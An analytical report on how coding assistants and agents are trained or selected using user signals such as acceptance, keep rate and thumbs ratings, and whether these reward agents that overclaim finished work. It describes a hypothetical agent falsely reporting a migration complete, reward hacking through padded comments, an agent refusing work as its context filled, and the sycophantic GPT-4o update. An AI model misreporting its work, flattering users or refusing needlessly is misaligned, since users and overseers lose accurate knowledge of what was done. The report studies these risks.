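# Product signals as rewards in coding assistants and agents, and whether they favour the appearance of success

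## What product signals are and the question they raise about agent reports

Product signals are records of how people use software, which the company that makes it treats as evidence of how well it works. Coding assistants, programs that use a language model to help people write software, generate many such records. The company can see whether a user accepted a proposed edit, kept the code, clicked a thumbs-down, typed an annoyed reply, asked again or never came back. Some companies use these records to train the next version of the model, and some use them to decide which version users get.

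Users can react only to what they notice, which raises the question of whether an assistant that has finished most of a job does better on these measures by reporting the whole job as done than by accurately reporting what is missing.

### From completing lines to reporting on finished work

The first widely used coding assistants offered inline completion. As the programmer typed, the tool proposed the next few words or lines, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing. The programmer could see the whole suggestion on the screen and judge it in seconds.

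A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, editing files and running commands. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. The agent ends its work with a completion report, a message in which it tells the user what it did and whether the task is done.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, moved quickly from inline completion to agents. In March 2025, Cursor had two and a half times as many completion users as agent users. InfoQ (2026) reported that by April 2026, agent users outnumbered completion users two to one. When SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, Cursor (2026) said it had gone from completing the next few lines of code to building "AI teammates". Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that SpaceX had renamed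 the product Grok Build by early December. SpaceX kept the agent harness, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, and the technical posts that document how the company uses its signals carry the name Cursor.

Coding agents are also being given larger jobs. In *Introducing Projects*, Lindh presented a Cursor feature from September 2026 that takes on a whole migration or a full app, hands parts of the work to subagents and keeps context over months.

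Anthropic studied how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before the user hears from it. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to CFA UK's repost of the findings, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Those stretches were at the 99.9th percentile, and the median stayed at about 45 seconds, according to a summary of the same study on jc-aiwiki. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time against 5% for new users, so they were still watching it even though they no longer checked every step.

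Many users also run several agents at once. Cursor found that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Someone running several agents can't follow them all line by line, so they rely on what each agent reports.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its own model. Most interactions were still short when they wrote, and the user's reaction arrived within an hour. As tasks get longer, they expect reactions to become rarer but "crisper", because the user will be judging a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That holds if the user inspects the outcome, but a user who reads only the completion report is judging the report instead.

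### Explicit ratings and implicit signals

An explicit rating is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a survey score, while an implicit signal is one the company infers from behaviour. Explicit ratings are scarce. The Qwen Team, who build Alibaba's language models, observe in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that users typically give no numerical score and convey their verdict through what they type and do next. The team counts it as implicit approval when a user takes the result and immediately adds a new requirement, and as implicit rejection when a user rewords the same requirement.

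Cursor's engineers interpret users' replies in much the same way. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain that a language model checks users' responses to the agent's first output for signs of satisfaction. They treat a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a pasted stack trace (the listing a program prints when it crashes) as a reliable sign of failure.

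The table lists the main signals. A session here is one continuous exchange between a user and an assistant or agent, from the first request to the last event the company records.

| Signal | What the company records | When | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | The share of suggestions or edits shown to users that they accept | Seconds or minutes after the proposal | The edit looked right |
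| Keep rate | The share of agent-written code still in the codebase after a fixed time | At set intervals after the edit | The code needed no repair |
| Thumbs rating | A click up or down on one response | Usually just after the response, if at all | The user liked or disliked the response |
| Session survey | A score for the session as a whole | When the product shows a prompt | General satisfaction |
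| Follow-up message | The text of the user's next message | The next turn | A new request means success |
| Pushback | A message or action that corrects, rejects, interrupts or reports a failure of the work | During the work or soon after | The agent got something wrong |
| Retry | The same request again, perhaps reworded | Soon after the response | The agent failed or misunderstood |
| Abandonment | A session that the user leaves without getting what they asked for | After the last event | The agent failed |
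| Retention | Whether the user comes back or keeps paying | Days to months later | The product is worth using |

The reading of abandonment is the least reliable, because a user who got everything they wanted also stops responding. Every row records either a person's reaction or what happened to some code. No row compares the agent's completion report with its record of actions, which is the comparison that would expose a false report.

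### How a signal reaches a model

Product signals can affect a model most directly through the reward, the number that training tries to increase. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends on users' reactions, whatever produced good reactions becomes more common, including behaviour the company did not intend. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve its intended purpose.

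A company can also use a signal to filter training data. It keeps the sessions that appear to have gone well and trains the model to imitate them. The Qwen Team tried a version of this, discarding every session labelled as failed or abandoned, and saw no significant gain. Filtering is coarser than a reward but has the same weakness. If nobody notices a false report, the session passes the filter and the model learns to imitate the report.

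The third use is as a source of test tasks. A company can turn a session in which users complained into a test for later models. When business customers choose to share data, for instance, OpenAI uses it to measure model quality and to inform evaluation and training. The user's reaction may only determine which tasks are tested, so what the test favours depends on how the company grades the answers.

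Finally, companies can use a signal to decide which version to ship. The standard method is the A/B test, in which the company randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares how the two groups behave. Heule and Katz describe Cursor running such tests on variants of its harness, measuring quality by keep rate and a model's reading of users' replies. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising context made a negligible difference, and the team shelved the idea. Companies may also watch a signal to see whether a release has made things worse. Scientific American reported that leaked source code for Claude Code contains a simple pattern-matcher that flags frustrated wording. An outside developer who wrote about the code told the magazine that the flag does not alter the model's responses and is "just a product health metric".

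Rewards and filters are used in training, which changes the model's weights. A/B tests are used in selection, which determines which candidate users get without changing any candidate's weights. Test tasks can be used for either. People easily confuse training with selection because the same signal can be used in both, but showing that a signal is used for one does not show that it is used for the other. For example, Cursor compares harnesses by keep rate, but that alone does not show that it trains a model on keep rate.

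A reward can also change an agent's behaviour more than an A/B test can, because it acts on a huge number of individual responses and can produce behaviour that no engineer proposed. An A/B test only chooses between versions that somebody has already built. Choosing between versions can still affect how an agent talks about unfinished work. Heule and Katz report that one model began refusing work as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, hedging that the task seemed too big. They reduced this behaviour by adjusting the prompt, without any training. Some of the refusals were probably needless and some may have been fair warning, but Heule and Katz give no breakdown.

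### One migration, two reports

Suppose a user asks an agent to migrate ten endpoints of a web service to a new framework. An endpoint is an address that other programs send requests to, for example to fetch an invoice. When the agent stops, eight endpoints work and two fail because they depend on a login check that the new framework handles differently.

The task could end with either of two reports on identical code. In report A, the agent writes that it has migrated all ten endpoints. In report B, it writes that eight work, names the two that still fail and explains why. Report A is overclaiming, which means reporting work or success that the agent's record of actions does not support. Report B is a candid partial report, which accurately tells the user which parts of the task are unfinished, failing or unchecked.

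What the company records after each report depends largely on the detection probability, the chance that a user discovers a false claim before the company records the signal. Suppose the user does not try the two broken endpoints that day. After report A, the user accepts the edits, perhaps clicks a thumbs-up, and asks for the next feature, which Cursor treats as a strong sign of success. After report B, the user may well accept the edits too, but the next message is likely to be "fix the other two". A language model sorting replies could label that as a new request or as a complaint. The user's rating is hard to predict, since some users will value the warning and others will be annoyed that the job is incomplete.

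An early reading of keep rate could put report A ahead of report B, even though keep rate measures code and the code is the same in both cases. The user who received report B knows which two endpoints to repair and has them rewritten within the hour, so some of the agent's code disappears. After report A, that code stays until somebody runs into the fault.

If the user runs a full set of tests straight away, the order probably reverses. The user with report A pastes in an error, clicks thumbs-down and trusts the next report less. The user with report B learns nothing new. Retention might eventually reflect the difference, but people stay with or leave a product for many reasons, including price and speed, and one false report would affect retention only slightly, if at all.

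The argument so far is a deduction from how the signals work. It shows that an incentive to overclaim could exist, and under what conditions. Evidence is needed to establish whether companies have built such an incentive into training and whether agents respond to it.

### What vendors' terms permit

The terms of the four vendors covered here specify only which data may be used for training. They allow training on individual users' interactions, subject to some form of consent or opt-out, and by default exclude most business customers' data.

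Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used interaction data from the individual plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. The data includes thumbs ratings and outputs the user accepted or modified. Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. GitHub also does not use code stored in private repositories, but its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) states that it may use prompts and snippets from work with Copilot inside those repositories.

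Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train its models on prompts, editor actions and code only when a setting called Privacy Mode is off. The setting is on by default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in such terms, noted a revision about codebase indexing in late August 2026 and still described Cursor as permitted to train when Privacy Mode is off.

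Since August 2025, Anthropic has let individual users choose whether their data is used for training, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended that choice to Claude Code. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). Responses to Claude Code's session survey, however, "cannot be used to train our AI models", according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. OpenAI may train on the content of individuals who use Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

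Permission to train on a record is weak evidence that the record serves as a reward. In *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 2026, Cursor disclosed that an attacker had copied stored agent sessions that the company was "permitted to use for model training". This shows that Cursor held the data and had the right to train on it, but not how it scored the sessions. GitHub reports that training on the interactions of Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several languages. GitHub therefore trains on such data and judges the result by acceptance, but it does not disclose whether acceptance is part of a reward. The pages from Anthropic and OpenAI do not name any signal as a reward.

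Two accounts document training models on people's responses. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor converts users' responses into rewards for its Composer model, and the Qwen Team trained models on labels drawn from the replies of senior engineers at its own company.

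## Accepted edits and code that stays in place

Cursor trains both its agent model and its completion model, Tab, on users' reactions. For Tab, the reaction is the keypress that accepts a suggestion. The faults of acceptance as a measure are comparatively well known, because several companies have published how they use it and researchers have studied large logs of it. Keep rate corrects some of those faults by measuring whether the code stays in place. Both measures depend on how closely people check the code.

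### From a suggestion to a keypress

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes how GitHub Copilot displayed and logged suggestions in August 2022. When the programmer paused, Copilot built a prompt from the surrounding code, sent it to the model and displayed the suggestion in grey at the cursor. If the programmer kept typing, that counted as a rejection, so the log did not distinguish suggestions the programmer turned down from those they ignored. For each event, Copilot stored the time, the action, the prompt and the suggestion.

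A logged rejection may come from a programmer who read the suggestion and disliked it, or from one who was reading documentation and never looked. Mozannar and colleagues used data from 21 programmers who had reviewed 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they were doing at the time. A model that predicted acceptance was right 61.9% of the time from the logs alone and 83.6% with the labels, so acceptance depends a good deal on the programmer's situation as well as on the suggestion.

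An acceptance is ambiguous too. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a study of code completion in JetBrains editors, cites earlier research in which developers often accepted a snippet and put off checking it. The log records the acceptance immediately, even if the developer later finds a problem with the code.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports an acceptance rate of about 30% for JetBrains' cloud completion, close to Copilot's 27.5% in 2022. The rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, so a company can raise it by improving its suggestions or by showing fewer of them. In *Mellum* (2025), a paper on its own completion model, JetBrains pairs the rate with a second measure, the share of all code in the editor that came from completion. An assistant that offered only one suggestion a day, which users were certain to accept, would have a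 very high acceptance rate but score close to zero on the second measure.

### How Cursor turns acceptance into a reward

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain dated September 2025, explains how Cursor trains Tab. Tab tries to predict the user's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Sometimes the user's next action can't be predicted, and it is best for Tab to suggest nothing.

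In 2022, Copilot used a separate filter to hold back weak suggestions. This small statistical model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead built that choice into the reward so that Tab itself would learn when to show nothing.

The post's simplified example gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the expected reward from showing the suggestion is

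0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. For any threshold *t*, rewarding an acceptance with 1 − *t* and a rejection with −*t* gives an expected reward of *p* − *t*. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest something there.

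Mozannar and colleagues work out where such a threshold ought to lie if the aim is to save the programmer time. Every suggestion costs time to read, and an accepted one saves the difference between writing the code and correcting the suggestion. Leaving aside the delay while the model runs, a suggestion is worth showing when

*p* > (time to check) / (time to write − time to correct).

If checking takes five seconds and an accepted suggestion saves twenty, the threshold is 25%. This assumes the programmer checks the suggestion before accepting it. If they accept first and check later, or never check, the suggestion will appear to save more time than it does.

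Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that needs user reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each update before it can compute the next one, and one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The reward, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, includes no test of whether the code works.

### Raising the rate by showing less

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

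GitHub has published similar figures for a Copilot feature that proposes the programmer's next edit. GitHub first trained this model on editing sessions recorded from internal volunteers. It then used reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading whether each edit is correct and whether the displayed change is easy to read. GitHub uses live acceptance after training rather than as a reward. It tests the most promising candidates on a small share of real requests and then decides which to ship.

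The last column below multiplies the two published changes, again on the assumption that they are relative.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | no change |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

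In November, acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while users probably accepted slightly fewer edits. This may still have been an improvement, since developers had complained of too many suggestions and the rate at which they hid suggestions fell by 25.6%. But the acceptance rate alone could not show whether the model had become better at writing code or at judging when not to suggest any.

Mozannar and colleagues used two weeks of logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, covering 168,807 displayed suggestions, to train models that predict which suggestions a programmer will accept. Hiding the suggestions that the models rated unlikely to be accepted would have removed 25.3% of the total, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

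At the aggressive setting, the filter would hide 529 of every 1,000 suggestions in the test data, including about 46 of the 225 that programmers had accepted. That leaves 179 acceptances out of 471 suggestions, or 38%. (The paper's formula gives 45.6%, which the paper describes as a likely overestimate.) The acceptance rate rises by more than two thirds, although the model that writes the code is unchanged and programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they wanted.

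### Which suggestions an acceptance reward favours

Mozannar and colleagues also tested using predicted acceptance to choose between suggestions. They took correct solutions to 164 short Python problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and cut each one off at every possible point, so that the candidates ranged from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the complete function. A model trained on the Copilot logs then scored each candidate by how likely a programmer would be to accept it. If predicted acceptance were a good way to choose, the complete function would score highest.

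When the prompt contained only the description of the problem, the highest-scoring length was spread almost evenly from very short to complete. When the prompt also contained the first lines of the solution, the model gave its highest score to a fragment from the first fifth of the solution in over 60 of the 164 problems. In at least 40, the first token alone scored highest.

The likely reason is that a short suggestion has fewer chances to be wrong. If each line has a 90% chance of matching what the programmer wants, independently of the others, all five lines of a five-line suggestion have a 59% chance of matching. Mozannar and colleagues point out that their model learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, so if those were mostly short, the preference for short suggestions may come partly from the data.

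GitHub met the same problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that users accept and keep, so short suggestions add little even when they are accepted, and text that users later delete doesn't count. GitHub's newer completion model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

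Rewarding a completion model only for acceptance therefore pushes it to offer little code, in pieces that the programmer can check at a glance, which is close to the opposite of overclaiming.

An early version of GitHub's model had a different fault: it wrote longer completions with too many comments, which GitHub describes as reward hacking. The company had trained the model further on code from nearly 10 million repositories and on synthetic examples of filling gaps in code, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness. Comments explain code to a reader but do not affect what it does, so the reward had favoured text that made a completion look more helpful without making the program work better. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It does not suggest that the comments were false or connect the fault to any signal from users.

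Before release, GitHub runs each candidate model's suggestions through build and test checks, has a language model score them, lets its staff use the candidate, and finally runs an A/B test. Acceptance is one of many measures in the A/B test.

Augment Code, another maker of coding assistants, trains on a broader record of behaviour. According to its *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024), the company stores the state of the editor and repository at regular intervals, along with the sequence of the developer's text edits. It uses this record to train a reward model, a separate model that scores completions, and then trains the completion model to score highly. The company says it does this because human labels are scarce, since a person might need a day to understand a large codebase well enough to judge one suggestion. The data came from Augment's own developers and from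 people who opted in with suitably licensed open-source code.

Augment Code says the gain on its internal benchmark was equivalent to doubling the model's size or training on ten times as much fine-tuning data, although its chart caption gives only double the data. The company built a reward from editing behaviour, but it does not explain which edits the reward model treats as good, so its account does not show what the reward favours.

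### Accepting an agent's work

An agent may change a dozen files before the user sees anything. The editor then shows a diff, which marks the lines the agent added and removed, and the user can accept all of it or reject parts. The bias towards small pieces is weaker here because the user asked for a whole task, but the user can no longer check everything at a glance.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers on how they review code from agents. 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% said they inspected diffs, and 38% said they relied on automated tests. About half (51%) said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

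Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025, *Sharp Tools*) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they knew. The developers reviewed diffs after 67% of the responses that changed code, and rejected the changes only 10% of the time. They resolved about half of the issues, so many unsuccessful attempts must have included changes that the developer accepted, at least for the moment. Developers working with an agent normally accept a change and then ask for another, so acceptance is a poor guide to whether the task is finished.

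### What keep rate adds

Keep rate is measured later, once the user has had time to change the code. If the user had to adjust the code by hand or send the agent back to fix it, Heule and Katz infer that the first attempt was lower quality.

Measuring keep rate after a delay gives users time to run the program, and gives tests and colleagues time to find faults. The rate therefore falls when users accept a suggestion on impulse and delete it at the first error, or when they remove code that worked but was not what they wanted. It doesn't require surveying users or inferring their mood, and an agent cannot raise it by politeness alone. If one version of an agent has a lower keep rate than another in a randomised test on similar tasks, there is good reason to suspect that something is wrong with the lower-scoring version.

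A high keep rate is harder to interpret. Code may stay because it works, because nobody has looked at it again, or because the project is no longer active.

The keep rate also depends on how the company counts. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives the example of a repository with 100 contributions. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. People have then modified 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions. A keep rate that weights every line equally mostly reflects a few very large edits.

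### Survival and vulnerabilities in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of how much agent-written code people keep in real work. Its September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 public repositories. All of these users had installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs sessions with coding agents and links them to commits (the saved sets of changes in a project's history), and had chosen to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and about 16% came from Entire's own repository. The users are early adopters working in public, and the dataset doesn't include companies' private codebases.

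Overall, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into users' commits. The figure was 65.0% in sessions classed as vibe coding, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where user and agent both contributed. Users deleted most of the other agent-written code before committing.

These figures count everything the agent wrote, including lines it later replaced itself. If an agent writes 100 lines, rewrites 20 of them, and the user commits 60, the 20 discarded lines still lower its rate. Baumann and colleagues also give a rate that excludes such lines, 65.4% overall and 69.9% for vibe coding. Both rates are measured at the commit, which is later than acceptance but earlier than Cursor's keep rate. By then the user has had time to try the code, but nobody has used it for long.

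Both figures are probably too high. If a user throws away everything the agent did, no commit follows and the session never enters the dataset. The figures also cover only the 47.7% of sessions with an unambiguous match between lines and commits. The September version's 59.4% is up from 44.3% in the first release, in April, but the mix of users and agents changed in between, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that agents improved.

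Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns known to be insecure, before and after each commit. Users kept the largest share of the agent's code in vibe-coded sessions, and commits from those sessions introduced 0.47 flagged vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by humans alone and 0.15 for those with mixed authorship.

According to the paper, the higher survival of code in vibe coding could reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny by users. The vulnerability figures are consistent with less scrutiny but do not establish it. Two Semgrep rules account for 46% of the findings, and one of them concerns the configuration of automated build jobs. People may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of software. These users also interrupted or corrected the agent about as often as others did, so they were not passive.

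### The same code with two keep rates

To see how much scrutiny can matter, suppose 70% of an agent's code is sound and users always keep it. The other 30% is defective, and users remove a defect only if they notice it before the company takes its measurement.

- If users notice 60% of the defects, they remove 18% of the code, and the keep rate is 82%.
- If users notice 20% of the defects, they remove 6% of the code, and the keep rate is 94%.

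The code is equally good in both cases. In general, if a share *b* of the code is defective and users notice a share *d* of the defects, the keep rate is 1 − *bd*. The company observes only the product *bd*, so it cannot tell whether a higher keep rate means that the code has fewer defects or that users notice a smaller share of them.

The effect is large enough to give a worse agent a higher keep rate than a better one. If a better agent has defects in only 15% of its code and its users notice 60% of them, its keep rate is 91%, three points below that of the worse agent with the inattentive users. With users who notice 60% of defects, an agent would have to cut its defects from 30% to 10% to reach 94%.

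Real users also delete sound code when plans change or they prefer another style, which lowers both rates. If the two agents in a comparison get equally careful users and equally hard tasks, *d* is about the same for both, and the agent with fewer defects has the higher rate. Random assignment in an A/B test makes the users and tasks similar at the start, but it does not keep *d* equal if one agent's behaviour leads its users to check less.

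The noticing rates in the example are plausible too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are short statements in code of what a function's result must satisfy. They had been asked to look for errors in code of only a few lines, yet they recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct and only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident in both judgements.

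### What happens to agent code later

If weak scrutiny lets defective agent code through, that code should need more repairs later. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added to 182 open-source repositories over about a year. Developers changed or removed agent code at a rate similar to human code overall, but agent code received corrective maintenance, such as bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate. A plain keep rate would have missed this difference, because it counts a line replaced to add a feature the same as one replaced to fix a crash. Projects that merged more changes without review also put more effort into maintaining agent code, about 6% more for each ten-point rise in the unreviewed share. This is a correlation, and projects that skip review may differ in other ways.

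*Will It Survive?*, by Rahman and colleagues, gives a more favourable picture. It compares agent and human code from 2,794 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. By the end of 2025, developers had modified 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines, giving each pull request equal weight. The paper also considers whether agent code lasts only because its defects surface later, in which case bug fixes should make up a clearly larger share of its eventual changes. They made up 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code, a difference Rahman and colleagues judged too small to support that explanation. This is evidence against the view that low scrutiny explains survival, at least for merged code.

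In the same study, agent-written and human-written lines changed at the same rate for the first 14 days and at different rates afterwards, so a company that measured keep rate at two weeks would have seen no difference.

The two teams disagree partly because their methods differ. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reran the designs of five published studies on one dataset and found that changing a single choice of method could change the result of each. Xia and Miller's finding on corrective maintenance depended on which changes counted as bug fixes. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers modified code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, sooner than human code. Only 3 did once the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together.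 A company comparing two agents by keep rate faces the same choices, and any one of them could change which agent looks better.

Code that stays can contain faults. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checkers over 302,600 commits by AI assistants and found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still present in the latest version of the repository. Most of the problems in the study concerned style or maintainability, which people may reasonably leave alone, but the checkers also found errors and security weaknesses.

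### How a completion report could change scrutiny

Keep rate is calculated without the agent's completion report, but the report can still affect it by changing how carefully the user checks the code. A user who reads that every test passes may not run the tests, whereas the user who got the candid report on the ten endpoints knew which code to rewrite. In the calculation above, a confident report lowers *d* and a candid partial report raises it. If candour raised the rate of noticing from 20% to 60%, the agent's keep rate would fall by twelve points on identical code.

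The advantage shrinks over a longer interval because users run into the defects. It could also reverse, since a user who discovers that an agent misreported one part of a job may recheck the rest or throw all of it away.

The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues offers some support for the first step, that misleading text about code can make people worse at checking it. Some participants saw a comment explaining the assertion, and the researchers varied its accuracy. Inaccurate or incomplete comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement to 0.58 times those with accurate comments. They also raised participants' confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25. Accurate comments brought no overall improvement over no comment. However, a comment on one assertion covers much less than a report on an afternoon's work, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone kept the code.

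However, many developers may pay little attention to what the agent writes about its work. The developers Kumar and colleagues observed read the agent's explanation after only 31% of the responses that changed code, less than half as often as they read the diff. They were working with one agent on a single task of under an hour, in a codebase they already knew, while a researcher watched. A developer who comes back to several finished jobs at once has more reason to start with the explanations.

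## Thumbs ratings and satisfaction surveys

A completion report can affect a rating directly, whereas it affects keep rate only indirectly. Users rate what they think the agent did, and the report may be most of what they know about it. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected star ratings from people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In their example of the interface, an agent has just built a login system. It ends its report by calling the system "production-ready" and stating that all functionality has been thoroughly tested. The prompt to rate the agent out of five stars appears directly below.

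Chen and colleagues chose this timing so that each rating would refer to a specific task the agent had just finished. But it leaves users almost no time to try the result before rating it.

### What a rating records

Thumbs ratings and survey scores don't record the user's reasons. When Claude Code displays the question "How is Claude doing this session?", it stores only the rating. Anthropic receives the transcript only if the user agrees to a separate request. Without the transcript, nobody can tell whether a high score came from working code, a quick answer or a false report that the user believed.

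In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback buttons in 2023 and 2024 and found that users could not change a rating after submitting it. A user who clicked thumbs-up and found a broken endpoint two days later could complain about a later response but could not correct the original rating.

### How a few raters can skew the average

The few users who give ratings are not a random sample. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that daily users were somewhat more likely to give thumbs ratings, though the respondents were not representative of all users. Morandi and Viswanathan (*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, 2026) argue that people give feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks.

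Suppose 1,000 people use an agent and 800 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the company receives 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of users are satisfied. Five more complaints would lower the figure to 39%. Collecting more ratings would make this percentage steadier, but it would still settle at 44%.

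If two versions of an agent have the same response rates, the one that satisfies more users will still tend to score higher. The comparison can go wrong when a version changes who responds. Imagine two agents that each leave 200 of 1,000 jobs unfinished:

- The candid agent tells all 200 users, and half of them are dissatisfied. At the response rates above, it gets 18 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, or 64% positive.
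- The overclaiming agent tells everyone that the job is done, and 50 users discover the truth before rating. It gets 19 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, or 79% positive.
- If the users who discover a false report are angry enough that 40% of them click, the overclaiming agent gets 20 thumbs-down instead of 5, and its score falls to 49%.

The ranking therefore depends both on how many users discover the false report and on how many of those bother to rate it.

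Morandi and Viswanathan tested how large such errors can get. They took a public dataset of model answers scored by GPT-4, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated users who rated selectively. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strong the selection was. Their statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed rough prior knowledge of how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Without that knowledge, the error was still 22 to 33 points.

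The correction needs outside information because different satisfaction rates can produce the same counts. A company would also get the example's counts of about 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down if only 44% of users were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to respond. The size of the errors in the simulation depends on the response patterns that Morandi and Viswanathan assumed. They also cite a real deployment in which ratings implied 34% quality and the corrected estimate was 83%, but the source is their own earlier filing.

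### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the reward used to train an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and then withdrew the updated model. The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses favoured pleasing users over candour. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested and released the update.

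In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several weighted reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

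Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while a signal based on thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.58 to 0.50. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.60 to 0.56, even though its primary score is still lower.

OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Because OpenAI used thumbs ratings in both training and the A/B test, the test was poorly suited to catching a fault that users rewarded with a thumbs-up.

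Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. Its other measurements were favourable, and it launched the model despite the testers' unease because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

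The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

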